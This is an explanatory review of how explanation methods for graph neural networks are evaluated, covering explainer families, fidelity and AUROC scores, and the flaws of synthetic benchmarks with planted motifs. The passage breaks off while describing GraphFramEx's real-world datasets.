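# Evaluating explanation methods for graph neural networks on real-world graphs

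## What a GNN explanation is and why real graphs lack an answer key

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges. Chemists draw molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A bank can treat accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and computer-vision researchers turn photographs into scene graphs, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "next to". A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions on a graph by repeatedly combining information from each node's neighbours with the node's own. GNNs now help to screen drug candidates and flag fraud, and people who act on these predictions often want to know which part of the graph a prediction depends on. An explainer tries to identify that part by scoring the input graph's nodes, edges or features by how much they affect the GNN's prediction. Researchers have published many explainers since 2019, but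 these are hard to evaluate because for most real graphs nobody knows what the right explanation would be.

### Message passing

Nearly all GNNs work by message passing. Each node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v^{(0)}$ that describes it; for an atom this may be no more than a code for its chemical element. Each layer of the network then updates the vectors of all nodes at once. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

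$$h_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Upd}\Big(h_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\mathrm{Msg}(h_v^{(\ell-1)}, h_u^{(\ell-1)}) : u \in \mathcal{N}_v\}\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_v$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. Msg computes a message from each neighbour, Agg merges the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean, and Upd combines the result with the node's old vector. After one layer a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after $L$ layers it reflects everything up to $L$ edges away and nothing beyond. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, the paper that introduced the first general-purpose explainer for GNNs, started from this fact. The neighbourhood within reach fully determines the prediction at a node, so an explanation never has to look outside it.

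In node classification, the GNN predicts a label for every node, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it pools the final vectors of all nodes into a single vector, then predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Explanations of node labels are specific to each node because an edge that determines one node's label can be irrelevant to its neighbor's label.

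### What an explainer returns

Explanation methods usually output a mask, which gives a number to each node, edge or feature. A soft mask holds graded scores, and a hard mask holds only ones and zeros. Keeping the top few scores turns a soft mask into a hard one, which people find easier to read. Soft masks also risk what Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call the "introduced evidence" problem in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of the early methods. For example, no molecule has a chemical bond with weight 0.4, so feeding one to the GNN may add information or noise that the original graph did not contain.

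Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a GNN after it has been trained. A self-explainable GNN instead has one module that picks out a subgraph and another that predicts the label from that subgraph alone. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) report that self-explainable models often lose predictive accuracy, while post-hoc methods may pick out features that merely correlate with the task. They also distinguish factual explanations, which mark the inputs with the most influence on a prediction, from counterfactual explanations, which are meant to identify the smallest change to the graph that would alter the prediction.

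Gradient methods are the simplest family. The gradient of the output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) used the squared norm of this gradient as an importance score. *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted gradient-based saliency maps and Grad-CAM from image classifiers to molecules and scene graphs. Grad-CAM uses the vectors in a late layer instead of the raw input. It gives each feature $k$ of that layer a weight, which is the average over all nodes of the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature. A node's importance is the weighted sum of its features in that layer, with negative totals set to zero.

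Plain gradients fail where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

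$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so $x$ receives a score of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, the whole change in the output. The scores of all inputs always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

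Another family learns the mask by optimisation. GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the GNN is already trained, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the GNN's prediction is least uncertain. A graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ edge subsets, far too many to try. Ying and colleagues instead use a mask that gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. They adjust the weights by gradient descent, with penalties on large masks and on weights that aren't close to 0 or 1, then drop the edges with low weights. The derivation assumes convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy, but they argue that the procedure often finds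 good explanations in practice.

GNNExplainer has to repeat this optimisation for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) replaces the separate masks with one small network, PGExplainer. It takes the GNN's vectors for the two ends of an edge and outputs the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. After training on many instances, PGExplainer explains a new one in a single pass, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in the paper's tests.

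Surrogate methods use a simpler model to imitate a GNN's behaviour near one input, without examining the GNN's internals. *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities. The method repeatedly replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average value and records whether the prediction changes significantly. It then discards the nodes that show no statistical dependence with the target and fits the Bayesian network to the rest. Unlike a list of scores, the result can express conditional probabilities. In the paper's example, the estimated probability that a node has its predicted role rises from 47.2 per cent when nothing is known about its surroundings to 65.8 per cent when the state of one particular neighbour is known.

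SubgraphX, introduced by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, searches directly for a connected subgraph. It starts from the whole graph and prunes nodes step by step, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide which prunings to pursue. It scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. The candidate counts as one player and each surrounding node as another, and the score is a weighted average of how much the prediction rises when the candidate joins each possible group of those nodes. Sampling makes the calculation feasible, but it still takes a lot of computation. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *ZORRO*, which introduced an explainer of the same name, could run SubgraphX only on their small synthetic dataset.

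These families define importance differently. A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, GNNExplainer searches for a subgraph that is enough to produce the prediction by itself, and a Shapley value averages contributions over many partial graphs. Two explainers can therefore mark different edges on the same graph even when both are implemented correctly, so choosing between them requires an outside standard.

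### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility or its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches the reason expected from human judgment or domain knowledge. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computed.

Suppose that a GNN sorts molecules into toxic and harmless, and that most of the toxic molecules in its training data contain a chlorine atom that has nothing to do with their toxicity. The GNN may well learn to rely on the chlorine. A faithful explanation would then mark the chlorine atom, which a chemist would find implausible. An explanation that marked the group that causes the toxicity would seem plausible to the chemist but hide the model's fault. The implausible explanation is therefore the useful one for anyone deciding whether to trust the GNN on new molecules. Yuan and colleagues argue in their survey that explainers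 should find the features that are "important for the model, not our humans". Plausibility still matters when the goal is to learn chemistry from a model that has already been validated, but it is not a substitute for faithfulness.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, a June 2026 survey, treats the lack of known correct explanations outside synthetic settings as the field's deepest difficulty and the reason faithfulness is so much harder to establish than plausibility. The survey defines plausibility as looking reasonable to a person, which is an easy standard to meet. Checking an explanation against expert knowledge is harder, because that knowledge is also missing for most real graphs.

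### Labels without reasons

A ground-truth explanation, or answer key, is the set of nodes or edges that a dataset's makers declare to be the right explanation. In artificial graphs, they can create one by attaching a motif, such as a five-node "house", and letting it determine the label. The labels in real datasets record only outcomes. MUTAG, a standard test set, contains 4,337 molecules in the version that Ying and colleagues used, labelled for their mutagenic effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The labels show whether a molecule causes mutations but not which atoms are responsible. The labels in the molecule datasets studied by Pope and colleagues also come from experiments, which established whether each molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, inhibits a certain enzyme or activates the oestrogen receptor. The labels for their scene graphs are even less informative about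 why a graph belongs to its class. A picture counted as "country" if its annotations matched a search word such as "farm", "cow" or "rural", and as "urban" if they matched "city" or "downtown".

Experts can sometimes annotate a dataset afterwards with the reasons for its labels, but Fontanesi and colleagues count only a few real-world datasets with such annotations, because the work requires specialised knowledge that is hard to obtain. In parts of chemistry and biology, that knowledge does not exist yet.

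An expert source does not guarantee a single answer key either. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer marked carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂ in MUTAG molecules. They described all three as known to be mutagenic. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules in the same data, so the presence of a ring does not distinguish the two classes. They included only NH₂ and NO₂ in their key and faulted GNNExplainer for marking the rings. They had no key for the harmless molecules, since no particular group makes a molecule harmless, and left those molecules out of the scoring.

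Even a complete and undisputed chemical key would give the reason for the label, not the reason for the prediction. Training rewards a GNN for getting labels right, so the GNN can rely on any pattern that correlates with the label. This problem exists even on artificial graphs. Yuan and colleagues concede in their survey that nobody knows whether a GNN uses the planted motif in the expected way, and they call the motif a reasonable approximation to the ground truth. Funke and colleagues say that collecting the true explanation of a prediction is "akin to asking the trained model what it was thinking", which they consider impossible. That comparison slightly overstates the problem, since anyone with access to a GNN can read every number it computes, but there is no agreed way to reduce those numbers to a handful of edges.

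A prediction may also have several correct explanations. On the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, Funke and colleagues found that non-overlapping parts of the input could each support the same prediction, because the same information reaches the node by more than one route. An answer key that listed only one of these explanations would count the others as wrong.

This makes a surprising explanation hard to interpret. If an explainer marks an edge that no expert would have chosen, the explainer may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the GNN relies on the wrong thing. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated these two cases from each other and from side effects of altering the input. They argued for their method from axioms instead, though most later work on graphs has continued to use empirical tests.

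### Scores with and without a key

Where a key exists, researchers measure explanation accuracy, the match between the explainer's output and the key. Let $T$ be the set of true edges and $E$ the set of edges that the explainer selects. Two common scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E \cup T|}$$

Both need a cut-off that turns graded scores into a selection. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, so 1 is perfect and random scores would get 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the explainer tends to rank true edges below the others. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), which scores nodes instead of edges, Integrated Gradients had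 an AUROC of 0.88 on one artificial dataset and 0.22 on another.

The share of nodes classified correctly is a poor measure of an explainer. Funke and colleagues point out that a motif may have five nodes in a neighbourhood of about a hundred others, so an explainer that marks nothing still classifies about 95 per cent of the nodes correctly.

Without a key, the standard scores compare the GNN with itself. Let $f(G_i)$ be the probability that the GNN assigns to its predicted class on graph $G_i$, let $E_i$ be the explanation, and let $G_i \setminus E_i$ be the graph with the explanation removed. In the probability version that Yuan and colleagues set out in their survey, the averages over $N$ graphs are

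$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus E_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(E_i)\big)$$

Fidelity+ is high if the GNN's confidence in its prediction falls sharply when the explanation is removed from the graph. Fidelity- is low if the explanation alone sustains the prediction, and it is negative when the GNN is more confident on the explanation than on the full graph. Some papers use other sign conventions, so readers need to convert their figures before comparing them. An explanation that covers most of the graph will usually do well on both scores, so a fair comparison holds the fraction of selected edges fixed. Both scores also depend on how the GNN responds to graphs with parts removed, which may be unlike any in its training data.

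For example, a graph might have 10 edges, 3 of which are in the answer key, and the explainer's top 3 edges might include 2 of those. The GNN gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on the full graph, 0.3 without the explainer's top 3 edges, and 0.8 with only those edges.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Needs a key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | yes |
| Intersection over union | 2 / 4 | 0.5 | yes |
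| Fidelity+ | 0.9 − 0.3 | 0.6 | no |
| Fidelity- | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 | no |

AUROC depends on the rank of the true edge that the explainer missed, which the table leaves out. If the other two true edges rank first and second and the missed one ranks fifth, the true edge ranks higher in 19 of the 21 possible pairings of a true edge with another edge, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the missed edge ranks last instead, that number falls to 14, for an AUROC of 0.67.

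The precision of 0.67 may reflect a mistake by the explainer. But if the GNN does rely on the third edge that the explainer marked, the explanation is faithful, and precision is below 1 because the GNN uses an edge outside the answer key. The fidelity scores can't distinguish these cases because they test the three edges together. Deleting only the third edge would give some evidence but not proof, since the same information elsewhere in the graph could keep the prediction unchanged even if the GNN uses that edge.

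A paper's choice among these scores still depends mainly on its data. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (October 2026) reports AUROC for only two of its datasets, both artificial, because the others lack annotated explanations. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (July 2026) compares explainers on ten real datasets, most of them molecules or proteins. It relies mainly on Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and also reports a stability score.

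## Tests on artificial graphs with a planted pattern

In 2019 Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which planted motifs determined the labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that the papers introducing PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX used the same datasets or close variants. By 2021 two groups had shown that a GNN can solve these tasks without using the whole motif, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

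### How the datasets work

BA-Shapes is a single graph for node classification. Its base has 300 nodes and grows by the Barabási–Albert (BA) process, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. The experimenter attaches 80 "houses" to random base nodes. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangular roof. The experimenter then adds one random edge for every ten nodes as noise. The GNN has to predict whether a node is the top of a house, a shoulder (where the roof meets the walls), a bottom corner or not part of a house. The answer key for a house node is its whole house.

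Tree-Cycles has the same design, but its base is a balanced binary tree with eight levels, its motifs are 80 six-node rings, and it has only two labels. The correct explanation for a ring node is its ring. BA-2Motifs, which Luo and colleagues introduced with PGExplainer, is for graph classification. Each of its graphs is a small BA graph joined to either a house or a five-node ring, and the label depends on which motif is present.

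Scoring takes three steps. The experimenter trains a GNN on the labels, runs the explainer on nodes or graphs that contain a motif, and compares the resulting edge scores with the key. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, did this for GNNExplainer on the two node-classification datasets. They reported the usual AUROC next to measures that they considered more informative:

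| Node type | AUROC | Area under precision–recall curve | Recall, top 6 edges | Recall, top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House top | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| House shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| House bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Ring node (Tree-Cycles) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Recall is the share of the key's edges that the explainer selects. Although the explainer's AUROC was 0.98, its top six edges included only about half of a shoulder node's house. AUROC can be this high because edges outside the key vastly outnumber those inside it. Suppose that a GNN can reach 200 edges from a node, six of which form the house, and that an explainer ranks six wrong edges first and the house edges next. Each house edge still outranks 188 of the 194 other edges, so the AUROC is 0.97, but the top six edges include none of the house. The area under the precision–recall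 curve penalises such errors more heavily because precision does not count the many edges that the explainer correctly left out.

The cut-off of six edges also gives the explainer information it would not have on real data. Experimenters choose it because they know a house and a six-node ring each have six edges. Raising the cut-off to 20 brings recall close to 1 for some node types, but at most six of the 20 selected edges can be right, so precision cannot exceed 0.3.

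Himmelhuber and colleagues also fed the trimmed explanations back into the GNN. For nodes at the tops of houses, 66 per cent of GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations changed the predicted label. Across all of BA-Shapes, the figure was 19 per cent for GNNExplainer, 18 per cent for PGExplainer and 39 per cent for CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method. CF-GNNExplainer's figure is the least damaging, because a counterfactual explanation need not be enough to sustain the prediction.

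### Why an accurate GNN may not need the motif

Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer raised a more serious objection in their 2021 paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They argued that the GNN often does not use the edges in the answer key, in which case a faithful explainer cannot find them. Chaszczewicz summarises the ways this can happen.

A GNN may predict one class by default. On BA-2Motifs, for example, it could learn to detect only houses and predict "ring" whenever it finds none. The ring then plays no part in the prediction, so an explainer that highlighted it would be wrong about the GNN but still get a perfect score.

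Redundant evidence is another problem. If part of a motif is enough to determine the label, the GNN does not need the rest, so an explainer should not be expected to recover all of it. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) also uses the term "redundant evidence" for answer keys that list only one of several correct explanations.

The GNN may also cause a low score. If it predicts labels poorly, it has probably not learned the motif, and the score reflects bad training. Some architectures also make the GNN process nodes outside the motif together with those inside it, so no explainer can isolate the motif cleanly.

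These problems can make a good explainer look bad, but an explainer can also do well for the wrong reason. Since a motif surrounds the node whose label it determines, marking that node's nearest neighbours may recover much of the motif. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from the target node. It does not use the GNN, yet *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that it performed best on synthetic benchmarks.

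Himmelhuber and colleagues measured the redundancy in BA-Shapes by giving a trained three-layer GNN various pieces of the graph around a node and recording the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the prediction is more certain. If the house were the true explanation, it should produce lower entropy than simpler or cruder alternatives. For bottom nodes it did, averaging 0.95, against 1.16 for the full neighbourhood within the GNN's reach and 1.24 for the target node alone. For top nodes, the house scored 1.21, only slightly lower than the target node alone at 1.25. For shoulder nodes, the full neighbourhood scored 0.93, slightly better than the house at 0.96.

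They then tried smaller motifs on left shoulder nodes. The house, the triangle and the square each led to the correct label in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. An explainer that returned only the triangle would have found a smaller explanation that worked about as well, but it would have scored lower for leaving out the rest of the house.

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, found the same flaw in their own Grid dataset. Half the graphs contain a three-by-three grid of nodes, and the answer key lists all nine. The base graphs contain no squares, so one square of four nodes is enough to identify the class. An explainer that marked exactly those four nodes would have an intersection over union of 4/9, or 0.44.

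Himmelhuber and colleagues propose replacing the planted key with one found by search. The experimenter would test several candidate motifs around each target node on the trained GNN and choose the one with the lowest entropy and the most accurate predictions. This would improve on the planted key by tying the key to the GNN being explained. But GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already search for subgraphs that make the prediction less uncertain, so a key chosen by entropy would favour them over methods that define importance differently.

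### A second rule in the same data

Even a perfectly accurate GNN may have learned a rule unrelated to the motif's shape. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, showed this on BA-2Motifs and two similar datasets, where a graph's average degree (the mean number of edges per node) separates the classes without error.

Each graph in BA-2Motifs has 25 nodes and contains either a house or a five-node ring. The house has the same number of nodes as the ring but one more edge. A graph with a ring has 25 edges, and since every edge touches two nodes, its average degree is 50/25 = 2. A graph with a house has 26 edges and an average degree of 52/25 = 2.08. A GNN can therefore classify every graph correctly by checking whether the average degree is above, say, 2.04.

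The study trained three kinds of GNN. Two of them, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) and GraphConv, learn separate weights for each layer. The third, the Graph Echo State Network (GESN), applies a recurrent layer whose weights stay at their initial values. The best model of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly. Fontanesi and colleagues then scored explanations against the planted motif and against a new key, which marks the nodes with a degree above 3 because they raise the average. Integrated Gradients had the following AUROCs on BA-2Motifs:

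| GNN | Key: planted motif | Key: high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| GraphConv | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The second key suggests that Integrated Gradients explained both GIN and GESN correctly and that the two GNNs had learned different rules. With the motif key alone, the explainer would appear to work perfectly on GIN and much less well on GESN. It is harder to tell which rule GraphConv learned because its explanations match both keys fairly well.

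Fontanesi and colleagues acknowledge that when all nodes have the same features, as they do here, Integrated Gradients tends to give high-degree nodes high scores anyway, so it matches the high-degree key well even on some GNNs that probably use the motif. Class activation mapping (CAM), which scores each node by its contribution to the final output, gives clearer evidence. With CAM, the AUROC for GESN rose to 1.00 on all three datasets when the high-degree key replaced the motif key, while the AUROC for GIN fell on all three. In the fourth dataset, where the colour of a house determines the label, average degree does not separate the classes, and both methods matched the planted key closely on every GNN.

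The argument depends on trusting the explainers. Benchmarks normally assume that the GNN uses the motif and judge the explainer on that basis. Fontanesi and colleagues instead assumed that Integrated Gradients and CAM work, and used them to find out what the GNN had learned. They set GNNExplainer aside as unreliable because its scores were mostly close to random, but they did not report its scores on the second key. Its AUROC of 0.37 for GESN on BA-2Motifs, for instance, was measured against a motif that GESN apparently did not use.

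A high score on a planted motif thus shows only that the explainer's output overlaps with the motif. It is evidence that the explainer has traced the GNN's computation only if there is separate evidence that this GNN uses the motif, and if a method that ignores the GNN scores clearly lower. If both conditions hold, the test shows that the explainer can find a small, compact pattern in one GNN on one type of graph. This is still useful, because an explainer that fails under such favourable conditions has a defect. Without those checks, a low score could be due to the explainer, the GNN or the answer key.

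### Better artificial tasks

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer recommended improving artificial graphs rather than giving up on them, because an experimenter can know the correct explanation only when the graph is artificial. They also considered deletion tests such as Fidelity+, the main alternative for real graphs, to be unsound.

In their counterexample, as Chaszczewicz reports it, a graph belongs to a class if it contains motif A or motif B. If a graph contains both, removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so a deletion test would rate each as unimportant even though the GNN uses both. They also objected that deletion produces graphs outside the range of the training data. The test is correct that neither motif is necessary, which partly answers the first objection but does not help a user who wants to know what the GNN relied on.

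They proposed three tasks, called infection, community and saturation. Longa and colleagues, who reused infection with small changes, describe it in full. The task starts from a random directed graph of 1,000 nodes where each possible edge exists with probability 0.004, so a node has about four incoming edges. Fifty random nodes are infected, and each node's features show whether it is infected. A node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node along the direction of the edges. The original version had five labels, for distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and at least 4, and used GNNs with four layers.

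The correct explanation for a node at distance 2 is the whole path from the infected node, because without the middle node the infection would not reach the target. Trivial methods should do worse here than on BA-Shapes, because a list of nearest neighbours would contain many nodes that are not on the path. When a node has several shortest paths, Longa and colleagues compare the method's explanation with each one and keep the best score. For a node far from any infection, the correct explanation has to include everything within the GNN's reach, because the prediction depends on there being no infected node anywhere in that area.

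The community task tests explanations of community detection, where the evidence is a group of densely connected nodes. The saturation task tests how methods handle negative evidence, which counts against the predicted class, and weak gradients where the output is flat. Faber and colleagues tried several gradient methods along with GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. According to Chaszczewicz, the gradient methods had mixed results, the two explainers designed for graphs did not perform well, and no method succeeded on all three tasks.

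One of these failures now has a mathematical explanation. Faber and colleagues had observed that GNNExplainer does not distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence. For example, if a GNN labels a node "red" because most of its neighbours are red, then the blue neighbours count against the prediction and uncoloured ones make no difference. GNNExplainer gives both groups low scores. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, traced this to the way the method learns its mask. Let $z$ be the GNN's raw score for the predicted class, so that the probability of the class is $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a raw score into a probability. Let $\omega_{ij}$ be the mask weight of the edge from $i$ to $j$. Leaving aside the penalty on intermediate weights, GNNExplainer minimises

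$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z) + \alpha \sum_{i,j} \omega_{ij}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large masks. The derivative for one edge is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \omega_{ij}} = -\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}} + \alpha$$

Gradient descent lowers a weight whenever this derivative is positive. It is positive for an edge that reduces $z$, and also for an edge that has no effect on $z$, because $\alpha$ remains, so both weights fall towards 0. He and colleagues prove that, without the penalties, the best weight for an edge is 1 if increasing it always raises $z$ and 0 if increasing it always lowers $z$. Few edges are guaranteed to behave so consistently, but the authors found that this holds surprisingly often in practice. As a remedy, they suggest running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target. Evidence against "red" then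 becomes evidence for "blue" and receives a high weight.

Artificial tasks are good at exposing problems like this one. The task isolated one kind of evidence, and the explainer's failure on it revealed a specific property of the method that would also affect real graphs.

### ShapeGGen

A single dataset tests an explainer on only one kind of graph. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built ShapeGGen, a graph generator that accounts for the pitfalls Faber's group described and lets experimenters vary the graphs. It is part of GraphXAI, a software library that also contains molecular datasets with ground-truth explanations.

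ShapeGGen starts with many copies of a motif and grows a small graph around each by preferential attachment, the mechanism behind BA graphs. It then connects these pieces so that every node has between one and $K$ motifs in its immediate neighbourhood, and labels each node with that number. In the basic version, $K$ is 2, the motif is a house, and 1,200 pieces averaging about 11 nodes each make up a graph of more than 10,000 nodes.

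Several features of this design address the pitfalls. Nodes of both classes have a motif nearby, so explanations have something to mark in either class. Where a prediction has more than one valid key, the scoring uses the closest match. Random explanations provide a baseline. ShapeGGen also produces separate keys for nodes, edges and node features. Experimenters can set the motif size, the number of informative features and the degree of homophily (the tendency of connected nodes to resemble each other).

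The published definitions still allow the node key to include motifs that have no bearing on the label. The key marks every motif node within the GNN's reach, which is three steps in the basic version, but the label depends only on motifs that touch the immediate neighbourhood. Four of the 11 node features also correlate with the label, so a GNN could get some of its accuracy from them instead of counting houses. ShapeGGen can generate a unique key for the labelling rule, but only testing the trained GNN can show that the GNN follows that rule.

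Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers: plain gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients), Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer. Each explanation consisted of the top 25 per cent of nodes, edges or features. They measured accuracy by intersection over union, and unfaithfulness by how much the GNN's output probabilities changed when it received only the selected part.

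No explainer was best on every measure. SubgraphX had the best averages across the node-classification datasets, with explanations about 146 per cent more accurate and 65 per cent less unfaithful than those of the other methods. Gradient-based methods came next. PGExplainer's explanations were the most stable under small changes to the graph. Plain gradients did best on node features, but their faithfulness score was only 0.001 better than that of random explanations.

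Explanations were less faithful when the motif was larger. With houses, the average unfaithfulness of the eight explainers was 0.75, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as highly unfaithful. With triangles it was 60 per cent lower. They concluded that existing explainers fail when the true explanation is large. Part of the gap may be due to the fixed limit of 25 per cent, since a larger motif is less likely to fit within it, however well the explainer ranks the nodes. Explanations were also 56 per cent more faithful on homophilic graphs, where connected nodes had similar features, than on graphs where they had dissimilar ones. The classic datasets could not have revealed this weakness because their nodes have no informative features.

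### The same explainers on eight architectures

Most earlier comparisons of explainers used a single architecture, usually the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN), which takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours. Longa and colleagues tested twelve explainers on eight architectures and six artificial datasets, including BA-Shapes and infection. They discarded any GNN with a training accuracy below 95 per cent. They measured plausibility as the AUROC against the planted key. They measured fidelity from the GNN's output on the explanation alone and, for graph classification, also on the rest of the graph, and rescaled the fidelity scores so that higher is better.

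The GNN architecture changed the results considerably. In graph classification, GCN was the easiest to explain on both measures and GIN the hardest, even though the version of GIN that Longa and colleagues used is about as simple as GCN. They suspect that explainers do well on GCN because researchers developed most of them on it. But in node classification, explanations of GIN had the highest fidelity, and those of GraphSAGE, another architecture that averages over neighbours, had the highest plausibility. The ranking of explainers also depended on the task. SubgraphX had the best average in graph classification and GNNExplainer in node classification, where PGExplainer did very poorly. The scores behind these rankings are somewhat inflated, because they count only the class that each explainer handled best for a given GNN.

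Results differed greatly between classes. In the Grid-House dataset, one class contains graphs with both a grid and a house, and the other contains graphs with only one of the two. More plausible explanations had higher fidelity for graphs with both motifs but lower fidelity for graphs with only one, where the explanations with the highest fidelity included parts of the random base graph. Longa and colleagues attribute this to "laziness", their term for a GNN that learns to recognise one class and treats the other as the default. They designed Grid-House to test whether a GNN can combine two patterns, but Fontanesi and colleagues later found that average degree alone separates the classes in a dataset built the same way.

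Laziness also appeared in House-Color, where the two classes are equally difficult because one has an all-blue house and the other an all-green house. Each combination of GNN and explainer scored well on both measures for only one of the classes. Some GNNs had apparently learned to recognise blue houses and others green ones. An experimenter therefore cannot predict from the dataset alone which class will become the default, and an explanation for that class may be meaningless.

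On BA-Shapes, several combinations had a plausibility close to 1 for house nodes, but nearly all of these had a fidelity below 0.7. Longa and colleagues suggest that these explanations matched the house well but missed a few of its edges, which was enough to change the prediction. If so, these GNNs needed the whole house, whereas a triangle or square was nearly always enough on shoulder nodes for the GNN that Himmelhuber and colleagues tested. The correct explanation for a node in BA-Shapes may therefore vary from one trained GNN to the next.

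The clearest evidence against using the planted pattern as the answer key came from the Stars dataset. Each graph consists of a random base with one to four star-shaped motifs attached, and the GNN has to predict whether there is one star, two, or more than two. Longa and colleagues gave the trained GNNs only the stars, without the base graph. Every GNN predicted "more than two", whether the input had one, two, three or four stars. An explainer that correctly returned the star from a one-star graph would therefore have produced an input that the GNN misclassified. The GNNs may have used the base graph as evidence. They may instead have failed because they had never seen stars without a base during training, and because they sum the vectors of all nodes, so that removing the base can change the prediction just by reducing the number of nodes. The experiment cannot separate these two causes.

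## The same explainers on synthetic and on real graphs

*GraphFramEx*, by a team from ETH Zürich, Yale and eBay China, is the most direct comparison of explainers on artificial graphs with planted motifs and on real graphs. It tested the same twelve methods on both. Personalised PageRank, which does not use the GNN, was the best method on the artificial graphs. Gradient methods did better on the real graphs, and the simplest of them came first.

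### Twelve methods on fifteen graphs

All the tasks are node classification. Three of the five artificial graphs are BA graphs with houses, nine-node grids or five-node "bottles" attached, and the other two are binary trees with rings or grids attached. Every node has the same features, so the GNN can learn only from the structure.

The ten real graphs are more varied. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of Wikipedia pages, which the GNN classifies by monthly traffic. Actor connects actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page, and Facebook connects official pages by mutual links. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin contain web pages from computer science departments, with labels such as "student" and "course". The graphs range from 183 to 22,470 nodes, and each node has between 500 and 4,714 features, which mostly record the words in a document or page.

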